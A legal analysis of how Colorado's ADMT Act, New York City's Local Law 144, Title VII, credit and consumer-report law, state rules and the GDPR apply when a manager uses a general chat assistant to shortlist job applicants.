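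Standard 2 assumes that people who look at the evidence can set the recommendation aside. The experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues gives reason to doubt this, because participants largely followed moderately biased recommendations even with all the CVs in front of them. Participants with little hiring experience might have failed the test of understanding, but they would have met the requirements for other information and authority. A rule that accepts careful reading as proof of independence could therefore miss decisions that the assistant changed. Standard 1 addresses this directly by emphasising a judgement recorded beforehand. It is also closer to the ordinary meaning of "de minimis", since a factor can be much smaller than another without being trivial.

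The presumption applies to each applicant separately, which produces odd results when the manager follows only some of the assistant's recommendations. Suppose twelve people apply, the assistant recommends A, B and C, and the manager reads everything and invites A, B and D. Eight of the nine rejected applicants were not recommended, so their outcome is consistent with the assistant's answer and the firm has to rebut the presumption. C was recommended but rejected, so there is no presumption for C, even though C competed for the same vacancy and received the same letter as the other eight.

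### The October draft and the lawsuit

The Department issued an interim draft of the rules on 6 October. According to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, which Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the draft adopts Standard 2 and keeps the presumption. It also seems to borrow from Standard 1, because a firm could rebut the presumption with consistently applied cut-offs and other evidence from the time of the decision, as well as with an independent review. Crenshaw also reports that applicants who asked for their data would be entitled to the final rank or recommendation itself, so a rejected applicant could learn that the assistant had ranked her eleventh.

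Crenshaw objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, since it also covers a trained reviewer who independently reaches the same conclusion as the tool. The objection holds at the first step, but the same draft lets the reviewer's employer rebut the presumption with evidence of the independent review. The dispute is really over who has to prove what happened. Putting the burden on the employer makes sense, because the applicant has no access to the prompt, the answer or the manager's notes. But an ad hoc user will often lose by default, because a manager who glanced at the CVs and asked a chatbot probably has no evidence to show, unlike a company with a formal process, which can produce dated score sheets.

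One of the August draft's employment examples also indicates that human involvement alone would not take a decision outside the Act. As Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* describes it, an employer uses AI to recommend people for promotion and two humans review the recommendations, but the employer still owes a full disclosure.

At the hearing on 26 October, business groups pressed for changes and more time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, testified that many of the draft rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility. The Attorney General must adopt rules on disclosures and consumer rights by 1 January 2027 but had apparently not published a final version by early December. The rules on material influence are optional, so the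 statutory test will apply with or without them. The Act does not make its start date conditional on the rulemaking being finished, although Davis Polk describes it that way.

Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued to challenge the 2024 Act in April 2026, that enforcement was then suspended, and that the case was still going in October. Because SB 26-189 has replaced the provisions xAI challenged, it is unclear how much of the lawsuit survives or whether the suspension would carry over. Zweifel-Keegan, writing on 20 November, still gives 1 January as the date employers' obligations begin.

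### When the maker never intended the use

A developer does not have to supply documentation for a tool that nobody marketed or supplied for consequential decisions. This holds even if the developer learns that customers use the tool that way, unless the use is consistent with what the developer intended and contracted for. OpenAI could therefore know that managers consult ChatGPT about dismissals and still not owe them documentation, provided it has kept such uses out of its marketing and contracts.

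The firm doesn't have to tell applicants where their data came from, or which version of the assistant the manager used, if it relied on the developer for that information and never received it. But the Act makes no such exception for the basic explanation of what the firm decided and what part the assistant played. The firm is also less likely to be able to offer a proper human review, because the reviewer needs to understand the tool's limitations and the developer had no duty to describe them.

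A firm that builds its own "CV Ranker" on a general assistant is in a better position in Colorado than it might be in the EU, where it risks taking on a manufacturer's duties. Colorado treats someone who deliberately changes a tool's purpose as a developer if the change makes it a covered ADMT. But it exempts those who develop and use a tool internally without making it available to anyone else for consequential decisions, so the firm would probably remain only a deployer. If it sold the tool to other employers, it would become a developer, and the August draft would require it to obtain the underlying model's documentation where possible and pass it on.

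The Act divides liability for discrimination in a similar way. Developers and deployers can both be liable under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination laws, and a court must allocate fault between them. Suppose a court finds that a screening product's maker bears 30% of the fault for a discriminatory shortlist and the employer 70%. The maker is liable for its 30% because it sold the product for screening. If the employer had instead used a general assistant whose maker never intended it for hiring, the maker would have no liability under this part of the Act, even if the assistant was biased.

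The employer cannot use the maker's position as a defence. The Act keeps a deployer liable for its own conduct, expressly including uses the developer did not intend, if the developer met its documentation duties. It also voids contract terms that shift liability for one party's own discrimination to the other, except when they protect a compliant developer against a use it did not intend. An assistant's maker can therefore ask business customers to cover its losses if they use the assistant for hiring when it was not intended for that, while a company selling a hiring tool cannot get the same protection for its own discriminatory acts.

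All of this holds only if the assistant is a covered ADMT. If the chatbot exclusion applies, the duties and these special rules on fault do not apply, but the employer is still subject to ordinary discrimination law.

### Who would find out?

Only the Attorney General can enforce the Act's duties, and applicants have no right to sue for a missing notice or explanation. According to ZwillGen, each violation counts as a deceptive trade practice with a penalty of up to $20,000, and each consumer can count separately. If the firm sent none of the nine rejected applicants an explanation, the theoretical maximum would be $180,000.

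A penalty anywhere near that for a single vacancy is very unlikely. Until 2030, if the violation can be cured, the Attorney General must first send the firm a notice and give it sixty days to fix the violation. The manager's firm could probably do so by sending the nine explanations late and offering each applicant a review. Crenshaw reports that the Department also intends to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjust. The Colorado General Assembly gave the Department only $46,190 for the new work in the first fiscal year, assuming it would need another 0.4 of a full-time post.

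A deployer that breaks the law knowingly or repeatedly may not get the chance to cure the violation. A manager who asks a chatbot to shortlist applicants for every vacancy could lose the firm that chance, even if each shortlist takes only a few minutes. But the Attorney General would first have to learn about it, and a complaint is more likely to come from a colleague who saw the manager do it than from the applicants, who are unlikely to know.

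## Does New York City's hiring law cover it?

Local Law 144 covers the manager with twelve CVs if the assistant's answer decides who gets an interview, or counts for more than any other factor. It doesn't apply if the manager treats the answer as one opinion among several. When the law does apply, an ad hoc user has almost no way to comply, because the firm would have had to get the tool audited and give applicants two weeks' notice before the manager used it.

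### Employers, agencies and two kinds of decision

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) applies to an "employer or employment agency" and never uses the word "deployer". Employers and agencies may not screen people with an automated employment decision tool (AEDT) unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city. The law sets no minimum size for employers, so the 40-person firm is not exempt. The tool's maker has no duty to arrange an audit.

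Neither the law nor the city's guidance addresses an employee who uses a tool without permission. The prohibition applies only to employers and employment agencies, so, as in Colorado, the firm is the natural party to hold responsible, even if it didn't know about the use.

The law covers only screening applicants for a job and screening employees for promotion. Of the four uses that managers reported in the Resume Builder poll, it covers promotions but not raises, layoffs or dismissals. Nor does it cover the landlord choosing a tenant or the official assessing a benefit claim. Applicants must also have applied for a specific position, so the audit and notice duties would not apply if the manager searched a database of old CVs for people to invite. The job must be based at an office in the city at least part of the time or, if fully remote, be associated with one.

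### When a chat answer makes the assistant an AEDT

The law defines an automated employment decision tool (AEDT) as a computational process, derived from artificial intelligence or similar techniques, that issues "simplified output" used to "substantially assist or replace" someone's discretion in an employment decision. The city's rules explain each part of this definition. They have been in force since 5 July 2023, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the city agency that enforces the law.

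The technique must generate a classification or a prediction, such as an assessment of how well a candidate fits the job. A computer must also have chosen at least some of the inputs, their relative importance and any other parameters to make the result more accurate. Excluding chat models because their training improves their answers in general, and not their predictions about job applicants in particular, would be a possible but strained reading of the rule. DCWP also deliberately broadened this part of the definition in the final version.

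Simplified output can be a score, a tag, a recommendation or a ranking, so "the best three" clearly qualifies. The rules exclude tools that only translate or transcribe existing text, but they don't mention summaries. A plain summary of each CV is probably neither a prediction nor a classification. However, a table that labels one applicant a "strong leader" does qualify, because the rules count assigning a skill or trait to a candidate as simplified output.

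Under the law's definition, coverage depends on how much weight the employer gives the assistant's output. Unlike in the EU, the maker's intent is irrelevant, so a usage policy that bans hiring decisions doesn't affect coverage.

### Only criterion, main criterion or one opinion

The rules define "substantially assist or replace" narrowly. An employer's use of a tool meets the definition only if the employer relies on the simplified output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds, including human judgement.

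If the manager invites the assistant's three picks without reading the CVs, the ranking is the only criterion and the assistant is an AEDT. It is still an AEDT if the manager interviews the three and makes the final choice in person, because the law applies to screening at any stage.

If the manager also reads the CVs and phones referees, whether the law applies depends on how much weight each criterion gets. Suppose the assistant's score counts for 40% of the decision, and experience, education and references for 20% each. The law applies because the assistant's score has the most weight. But if the manager describes the same process as 40% assistant and 60% "my own overall judgement", the law doesn't apply. An equal split also falls outside the law, since the assistant's score has to outweigh each of the other criteria. Most managers never assign weights, so the firm is free to describe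 them afterwards.

The overruling test is easier to apply if the manager wrote down a shortlist before asking the assistant. Suppose the manager lists candidates A, B and D, and the assistant then recommends A, B and C. The law covers the assistant if the manager replaces D with C because of that recommendation. It doesn't if the manager keeps D, or if the assistant had agreed with the original list.

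New York City's rules contain no presumption of influence like the one in Colorado's draft rules. They are also based on the assumption that an opinion with less formal weight has less effect, which the experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues gives reason to doubt.

### How the bias audit works

For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates a selection rate for each group, which is the number selected divided by the number who applied. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. Suppose an employer's screening tool has assessed 400 applicants whose sex is known:

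| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 160 | 64 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Women | 240 | 72 | 30% | 0.75 |

The women's ratio is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75, which is below the 0.8 threshold in the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb that US agencies use to spot possible discrimination. The auditor repeats the calculation for race and ethnicity, and for their combinations with sex. If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median.

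Local Law 144 requires only the audit and its publication. It doesn't require the employer to change or stop using a tool with a low ratio, although a low ratio could help someone bring a claim under ordinary discrimination law.

Missing data can change the ratios considerably. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) calculated how far ratios could move if all the applicants of unknown sex or race belonged to one group. If the tool in the example above also assessed 40 people of unknown sex, the published ratio of 0.75 would be compatible with a large disparity or none. If all 40 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 72 / 280, or about 26%, and their ratio 0.64. If it selected all 40, the rate would be 112 / 280, or 40%, and the ratio 1.00.

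### Why the audit fits a chat so badly

The numbers for a single vacancy are too small to be useful. Suppose six of the twelve applicants are men and six are women, and the assistant picks three. The most equal split possible is two of one sex and one of the other, which gives an impact ratio of 0.5, so any choice of three would miss the four-fifths threshold. The city's sample tables also have fourteen combinations of sex with race and ethnicity, which is more than the number of applicants.

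The rules partly allow for missing data. An audit normally uses historical data, which are records of how the tool assessed real applicants, and several employers can pool theirs. An employer using a tool for the first time can rely on other employers' data or on test data created for the audit. But employers who consult a general assistant ad hoc are unlikely to have kept such records, and the maker's chat logs don't show which applicants the managers invited. The auditor also can't guess people's race or sex from their names, because the city does not accept inferred demographic data.

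A harder problem is deciding what the auditor should test. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) argue in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* that "the tool" is already hard to define when hiring software combines a CV parser, a matching algorithm and a cut-off from different suppliers. They add that the rules assume a system stable enough for an annual audit but don't explain which changes require a new audit. With a chat assistant, the prompt changes too. One manager might ask for "the best three" and another for "someone energetic who'll fit in", and the answer can also depend on the order of the CVs. Applicants would learn little from a general audit of ChatGPT about how it handles either request.

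The city's rules leave auditors to decide much of how an audit is done. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules do not specify how auditors should access the algorithm, what evidence they should collect or how they should interpret it.

The notice requirement poses a similar problem. The notice must reach applicants at least ten business days before the employer uses the tool and describe the qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. An employer that plans ahead can meet the deadline by posting a standing notice on its website. But a manager who asks an assistant for "the best three" hasn't specified any characteristics and may not know which ones it considered.

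### What an employer could audit instead

A firm that wants to use a general assistant for screening could have a fixed procedure audited. It would choose a model version, write one prompt with explicit criteria, put every CV in the same format and forbid managers to depart from the procedure. An independent auditor could then run the procedure on thousands of paired CVs, as researchers do. This would probably satisfy the law, because DCWP sets no requirements for test data beyond an explanation of its source and why the auditor used it. The custom "CV Ranker" that an HR officer might build is also easier to audit than an open chat because its instructions are fixed, provided the underlying model stays the same.

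The auditor should also shuffle the CVs and repeat the requests, although the law doesn't require this. The required impact ratios compare groups, so they can't show that an applicant lost an interview because of her place in the list. An assistant that picked applicants at random would have ratios close to 1 over a large enough sample and would appear to pass, even though it was useless for choosing staff.

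Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend auditing the whole hiring system and monitoring it continuously. For the 40-person firm, that could mean recording who applies and who gets an interview for every vacancy, whichever tools the managers use. These records would reflect human bias and perhaps some effects of unapproved chats. But ten vacancies a year with twelve applicants each would produce only 120 records, enough to detect only a very large disparity. The firm would also still need an audit of the tool itself to comply with the law.

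### Few employers posted audits

The first large check on compliance took place in autumn 2023, a few months after enforcement began. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, spending up to thirty minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

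The other employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer may have no AEDT, or may have decided that its tool doesn't meet the definition, and an outsider can't tell which. *Null Compliance* is named for this situation, in which missing paperwork proves neither compliance nor a violation. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample was mostly employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent small firms.

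Gerchick and colleagues later collected all the audits they could find up to November 2024, which came to 116 from 31 organisations. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published one. Of the 116 audits, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8, and 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Under the extreme assumption that all applicants with missing data belonged to a single group, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. If these applicants resembled the others, the figure was 28%.

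The test data were sometimes useless for detecting bias. One audit used randomly generated scores, and another used data that gave every group the same selection rate. An employer that audits a chat assistant with test data could therefore meet the formal requirement without learning whether the assistant is biased.

### Enforcement, and what has changed

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how DCWP enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025, and called the system "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline about AEDTs never reached the department. DCWP had reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set.

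Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that those 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published audits. So the department was checking employers that had at least tried to comply. A firm whose manager secretly uses a chatbot would not be on such a list.

Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits, report that DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations and part of another. The agency promised to handle complaints better, consult the city's technology office and ask for demonstrations of tools. It declined to look for violations beyond the complaints it receives or to find out why it receives so few. It said it relies mainly on complaints because its resources are limited.

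Accounts differ on whether DCWP needs a complaint before it acts. *Null Compliance* describes enforcement as dependent on complaints, with no power to investigate proactively, while the Comptroller found that the law allows proactive enforcement. The Comptroller's reading seems better, because the law lets the city bring proceedings to correct violations and does not require a complaint first.

The department's leadership and resources have changed since that response. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), published in November, reports that Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, has been commissioner for ten months. The mayor, Zohran Mamdani, has given the department more money and staff, and it has a new research and analytics division. Algorithmic decision-making is among its priorities, and WilmerHale advises companies to inventory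 their automated employment decision tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine has also emphasised enforcing existing laws in the city's strategy on AI. The department's earlier refusal to look for violations is therefore a poor guide to what it will do now.

Even a more active department would find a chat harder to inspect than a product. It can ask an employer to demonstrate its screening software, but the manager's chat is in a personal account and may not appear in any inventory. DCWP asks people who complain to give the name and type of the tool, which the nine rejected applicants don't know. The penalty for a first violation is at most $500, and further violations on the same day carry the same maximum. If the city counted one unlawful use and twelve missing notices, one per applicant, the firm would owe up to $6,500.

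## Which laws apply whatever tool was used?

Discrimination law, credit law and data protection law apply to the decision or to the applicants' data, so they cover the manager's shortlist even if no AI statute covers the assistant. The firm is liable for a discriminatory shortlist whether the manager drew it up alone or copied it from a chatbot. But the nine rejected applicants are unlikely to find out what happened, and even less likely to be able to prove it.

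### The firm answers for its manager

The main US federal law is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers with at least fifteen employees from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. According to the National Law Review, it applies to AI hiring tools in the same way as to any other selection procedure. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) wrote this principle into the state's own discrimination statute, and since 1 October 2026 employers have not been able to use their reliance on such a tool as a defence.

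Lack of approval for the tool makes little difference here, although it raises real doubts under the EU AI Act. Employers are generally liable for what their staff do within the scope of their jobs. The California Civil Rights Council's *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025) states this explicitly for managers and supervisors. Choosing whom to interview is part of a manager's job, even if the manager uses a forbidden app to do it. Most US courts do not hold managers personally liable under Title VII, so the firm is normally the only defendant.

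The assistant's maker is harder to sue. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that a rejected applicant could sue a screening-software company as the agent of the employers that used its product. California's rules also define an agent as someone who exercises a function "traditionally exercised by the employer", such as screening applicants, on the employer's behalf. The argument that a general assistant's maker is an agent is much weaker, because the maker doesn't know that the firm has a vacancy, while a screening vendor takes on that function knowingly.

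Similar rules apply to the landlord and the official. The federal Fair Housing Act exempts some very small landlords, such as those who live in the building they rent out, if it has no more than four homes. But the Civil Rights Act of 1866 forbids intentional race discrimination in renting out property and has no such exemption. The Constitution binds a US benefits agency, and so does Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 if the agency receives federal money. The Justice Department now reads Title VI as covering only intentional discrimination.

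### Intentional discrimination and disparate impact

US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination, from disparate impact, where a neutral-looking practice disadvantages one group without good reason.

A chat can be unusually good evidence of intent. If the manager asks for "someone young who'll fit in", the prompt records an unlawful preference in the manager's own words. A separate federal law covers age discrimination, protecting people aged 40 and over at employers with at least twenty employees. If the preference affected who got an interview, it hardly matters how the assistant responded to the word "young". A manager who asks for a racially balanced shortlist also risks a disparate treatment claim, because this means choosing people by race, even if the aim is to even out the numbers.

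The law is less clear if the manager asks neutrally for "the best three" and the assistant marks an applicant down because of her name. One could argue that she lost the interview because of her race, since a different name would have changed the result. But disparate treatment normally requires the employer to have a discriminatory motive, and the manager had none. A court might accept the argument if the manager knew about the bias and kept using the assistant. Otherwise, disparate impact fits the facts better.

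The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power*. The company had required a high school diploma or a pass in an intelligence test for jobs that needed neither, which excluded more Black applicants. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion by the Justice Department's legal advisers, describes how a case now proceeds:

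1. The applicant shows that a "particular employment practice" causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

Title VII does not forbid arbitrary decisions as such, so some of the faults researchers have found in chat assistants fall outside both kinds of discrimination. For example, favouring whichever CV comes last is a bad way to choose staff, but it has no disparate impact unless one group's CVs tend to come first.

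### Current US federal policy

The federal government is trying to end disparate-impact liability. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs all agencies to give such claims low priority, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has since adopted a policy of closing disparate-impact complaints. A worker has sued the EEOC over the policy, but Seyfarth Shaw doubts the case will change the agency's priorities.

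On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel went further and called the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines unconstitutional. In its view, they push employers to make race-based decisions to avoid lawsuits. The office would presume that selection procedures are related to the job and hold employers liable only for irrational or arbitrary practices. Applicants would also have to show, from the first stage of a lawsuit, that the practice itself caused the disparity. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the EEOC has sent a proposal to withdraw the guidelines to the White House for review. The EEOC has already removed its guidance on AI in hiring from its website.

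The government is also moving to stop collecting information that could reveal disparities. Olson and Savage (2026) reported in *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* that the EEOC voted 2 to 1 in July to stop requiring employers to submit annual figures on the race and sex of their workforce, subject to public comment and a final vote. The requirement covers companies with at least 100 employees, so the 40-person firm would not normally have had to report.

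Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm, notes that the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion neither amends Title VII nor binds courts. Applicants and state agencies can still bring disparate-impact cases, and the EEOC can still pursue intentional discrimination. The EEOC rarely sues, though. Littler, an employment law firm, counted about 97 EEOC lawsuits on substantive issues in the year to September 2026, while Olson and Savage put the complaints it receives at more than 88,000 a year, or roughly 900 for every lawsuit.

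### Why the applicants can seldom prove a case

Each of the nine rejected applicants knows only that the firm turned her down. She hasn't seen the other CVs, the prompt or the answer, and has no particular reason to suspect that the firm used a chatbot. She normally has only 180 days to file a complaint with the EEOC, or 300 where a state agency enforces a similar law.

Even the full shortlist would not prove much. Suppose six applicants are men and six are women, and the assistant picks three men. There are 220 ways to choose three people from twelve, and 20 of them consist only of men, so a random draw would produce this result about 9% of the time. Courts often look for a probability below 5%, so even the most lopsided shortlist possible would fail as statistical evidence on its own. If a second vacancy of the same size had the same result, the probability of both happening by chance would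 be below 1%, but applicants normally cannot see the shortlists for two vacancies.

An applicant who combined several vacancies would still have to identify the practice that caused the disparity. The firm could argue that there wasn't one, because the manager worded each request differently and sometimes didn't use the assistant at all. But Title VII lets a court treat a whole decision-making process as one practice if its elements can't be separated for analysis, and an undocumented mixture of a manager's judgement and a chatbot's answers seems a good candidate. The Mobley case shows why purpose-built products are easier to challenge. Derek Mobley could cite a pattern because he alleged more than a hundred rejections by employers that used the same company's software.

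If an applicant does sue, the manager's chat with the assistant may help her more than the manager's memory would. An expert could rerun the prompt hundreds of times with only the names changed, which nobody can do with a human recruiter. This works only if the chat was saved and the same model is still available. California's rules require employers to keep automated-decision data for four years, but that is little help when the chat is in the manager's personal account.

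EU discrimination law gives applicants some extra help by shifting the burden of proof to the employer once an applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination. In *Meister* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whether the employer hired someone else, but that a complete refusal to give information can be one of those facts. A rejected applicant can also use data protection law to ask what happened to her CV, as explained below.

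### Credit refusals and consumer reports

Someone refused a loan in the United States is in a better position, because lenders have to give reasons. If a loan officer pastes an application into a chat assistant and declines it on the assistant's advice, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires the lender to notify the applicant within thirty days of receiving the complete application. The lender must also give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. It isn't enough to say that the applicant did not meet the lender's internal standards or that their score was too low.

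The lender has to give the applicant its real reasons, but an officer who followed the assistant may not know them, because the assistant's explanation may not be the true one. The officer can avoid this problem by basing the decision on facts in the file, such as a debt-to-income ratio, and giving those as the reasons. The notice requirement therefore discourages officers from simply following an assistant, although it doesn't mention AI.

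Recent changes to Regulation B have weakened protection against discrimination but apparently not the duty to give reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a final rule in April 2026, and it took effect on 21 July. PYMNTS's *CFPB Final Rule on Credit Unchanged From Industry-Supported Proposal* lists the three subjects it amends: disparate impact, discouraging people from applying, and credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The rule removed a reference to disparate impact that, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, had been in the regulation since 1977.

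It is uncertain whether courts will accept the CFPB's new position, as Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* observes. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that rejected borrowers may still try to bring such claims themselves under the Act. Many states also have their own rules on disparate impact, and Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* gives New Jersey as an example.

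The Fair Credit Reporting Act matters more to the landlord. It covers reports from companies that compile information on people, such as credit files, tenant-screening reports and background checks. If the landlord pastes a tenant-screening report into an assistant and rejects the applicant partly because of the report, the landlord must tell the applicant, name the company that supplied the report, and explain the applicant's right to get a free copy and dispute errors. These duties apply even if the landlord owns only one flat.

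Employers must get an applicant's written permission before they obtain a background report, and must give the applicant a copy before rejecting them because of it. The manager in the example has only the CVs that applicants sent in, so these rules don't apply. The assistant's ranking doesn't obviously count as a consumer report either, because the assistant's maker doesn't gather or evaluate information to supply such reports. This conclusion would be easier to dispute if the maker sold a feature that searches the web and compiles profiles of job applicants.

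### California, Illinois and Connecticut

Some states have added rules on automated employment decisions to their ordinary discrimination and privacy laws. The rules differ mainly in how much a tool must contribute to a decision before they apply. Colorado's threshold, material influence, is somewhere in the middle.

| Law | What the tool must do | Does human involvement take it outside the rules? |
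| --- | --- | --- |
| California civil rights rules | Make a decision or "facilitate" a human one | No |
| Illinois Human Rights Act | The employer must "use" AI in recruitment, hiring, promotion, dismissal and so on | No |
| Connecticut's 2026 Act | Be a substantial factor used to make or "materially influence" a decision | Only if the output did not meaningfully alter the outcome |
| California privacy rules | "Replace" or "substantially replace" human decision-making | Yes, if the human involvement passes a three-part test |

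California's civil rights rules have applied since 1 October 2025 to employers with at least five employees. Their word "facilitates" sets a low threshold, which probably covers a manager who only has the assistant summarise the CVs, since the summaries make the choice easier. The consequences of being covered are modest, because the rules don't require employers to notify applicants. They confirm that employers must not discriminate through such a system and must keep the records. A court can also consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and recent the tests were, and what it did about the results. The manager with twelve CVs will not have done any testing, and the rules expressly make a lack of testing relevant too.

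Illinois Public Act 103-0804, in force since 1 January 2026, forbids employers to use AI that "has the effect" of subjecting employees to discrimination, so an applicant doesn't need to prove intent. The Act explicitly covers generative AI. It applies however little the AI's output influenced the decision, and it can cover an employer with a single employee. Employers must also give notice when they use AI for the purposes the Act lists. The text refers to notice to "an employee", but the list begins with recruitment and hiring, so the requirement probably includes applicants too. A firm that doesn't know a manager is using a chat assistant for these purposes will break the notice rule.

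Connecticut's new notice rules resemble Colorado's but cover only employment. "Deploy" means putting the technology into use, so a manager who asks a chatbot to pick the best three candidates could make the firm a deployer. The definition of a covered tool excludes spreadsheets, calculators and similar tools as long as they don't influence the decision, but it has no equivalent of Colorado's exclusion for chatbots. Whether the assistant is covered therefore doesn't depend on what its maker's usage policy forbids.

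These duties apply to systems deployed on or after 1 October 2027 (Holland & Knight, 2026). From then on, the firm would have to write to all twelve applicants before the decision, naming the assistant and describing which personal data it will process and how it will assess them. An ad hoc user would struggle to write that description, as with New York City's notice. As in Colorado, the assistant's maker has to supply the necessary information only if someone marketed, configured or supplied the technology for such decisions. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the notice rules, although applicants can still complain about discrimination.

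California's privacy rules, which apply from 1 January 2027, have the highest threshold and the most demanding duties. The California Privacy Protection Agency deleted the term "artificial intelligence" from them but maintains that they can still apply to AI. Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology* quotes the definition, under which a tool substantially replaces human decision-making if the business uses its output to decide "without human involvement". To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

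If the manager invites the assistant's three picks without opening the CVs, no human is involved in this sense. If the manager reads all twelve CVs, considers the ranking critically and agrees with it, the rules don't apply, even if the ranking changed the outcome. The experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues suggests this exemption is generous.

These rules probably don't cover the 40-person firm. As Zweifel-Keegan explains, they apply only to businesses that have more than about $28 million in annual revenue, process the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn over half their revenue from selling or sharing such information. A firm of 40 would need about $700,000 in revenue per employee to pass the first threshold.

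A larger employer would have to notify applicants when or before it collects the data and, if they ask, tell them how the tool produced its output and how the business used it. It would also have to let them opt out or appeal to a human. It could skip the opt-out or appeal if it used the tool solely to assess whether someone can do the job, and the tool works for that purpose and doesn't discriminate unlawfully. An employer that has never tested its managers' chats would struggle to show that the tool works or that it doesn't discriminate.

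Other states have been more cautious. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026) notes that Texas requires proof of intent for discrimination claims under its AI law. It also reports that the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement in July suggesting that federal law may override Colorado's new Act, because the Act's liability rules could pressure developers to alter their models' outputs. That theory fits ordinary discrimination claims against employers poorly, because Title VII expressly leaves room for state discrimination laws and an employer can comply with them by not copying the chatbot's shortlist.

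### Pasting CVs into a chat under the GDPR

In the EU, the GDPR applies as soon as the manager pastes in the CVs, whatever the assistant answers. The firm is fairly clearly the controller of the applicants' data. In *juris* (2024), the Court of Justice held that a controller can't avoid paying compensation just by showing that someone acting under its authority ignored its instructions. An unenforced ban on chatbots would therefore be a poor defence.

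With a business account, the assistant's maker normally acts as a processor, which means it handles the data on the firm's behalf under a contract that limits how it may use them. The firm still needs a legal basis for using the data and must tell applicants who receives them. With a free personal account, there is usually no such contract with the firm, and the maker may use conversations for its own purposes, such as training models. In that case, the manager has passed twelve applicants' employment histories to another company without telling them.

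The Dutch data protection authority warned in August 2024 that employees who enter personal data into a chatbot against their employer's rules cause a data breach. The authority considers the practice often unlawful even when the employer allows it, though it does not then regard it as a breach. A firm that discovers the manager's chat may have to report it to the authority within 72 hours, unless the chat is unlikely to put the applicants at risk.

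The GDPR doesn't apply to individuals engaged in a "purely personal or household activity". This exemption resembles the AI Act's exception for personal use, but the Court of Justice has interpreted the GDPR's version strictly. In *Ryneš* (2014), a homeowner who put up a camera after attacks on his house lost the exemption because the camera also filmed the public street. A landlord who collects payslips and references has a commercial purpose, earning rent, so the exemption almost certainly doesn't apply, even if he lets only one flat. The exemption does cover the job-seeker who pastes in her own CV. Parents choosing a nanny are a borderline case, because the nanny will work in their household but they are also recruiting an employee.

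With some exceptions, Article 22 of the GDPR forbids decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. For years, companies could argue that Article 22 didn't apply because an employee always approved the result.

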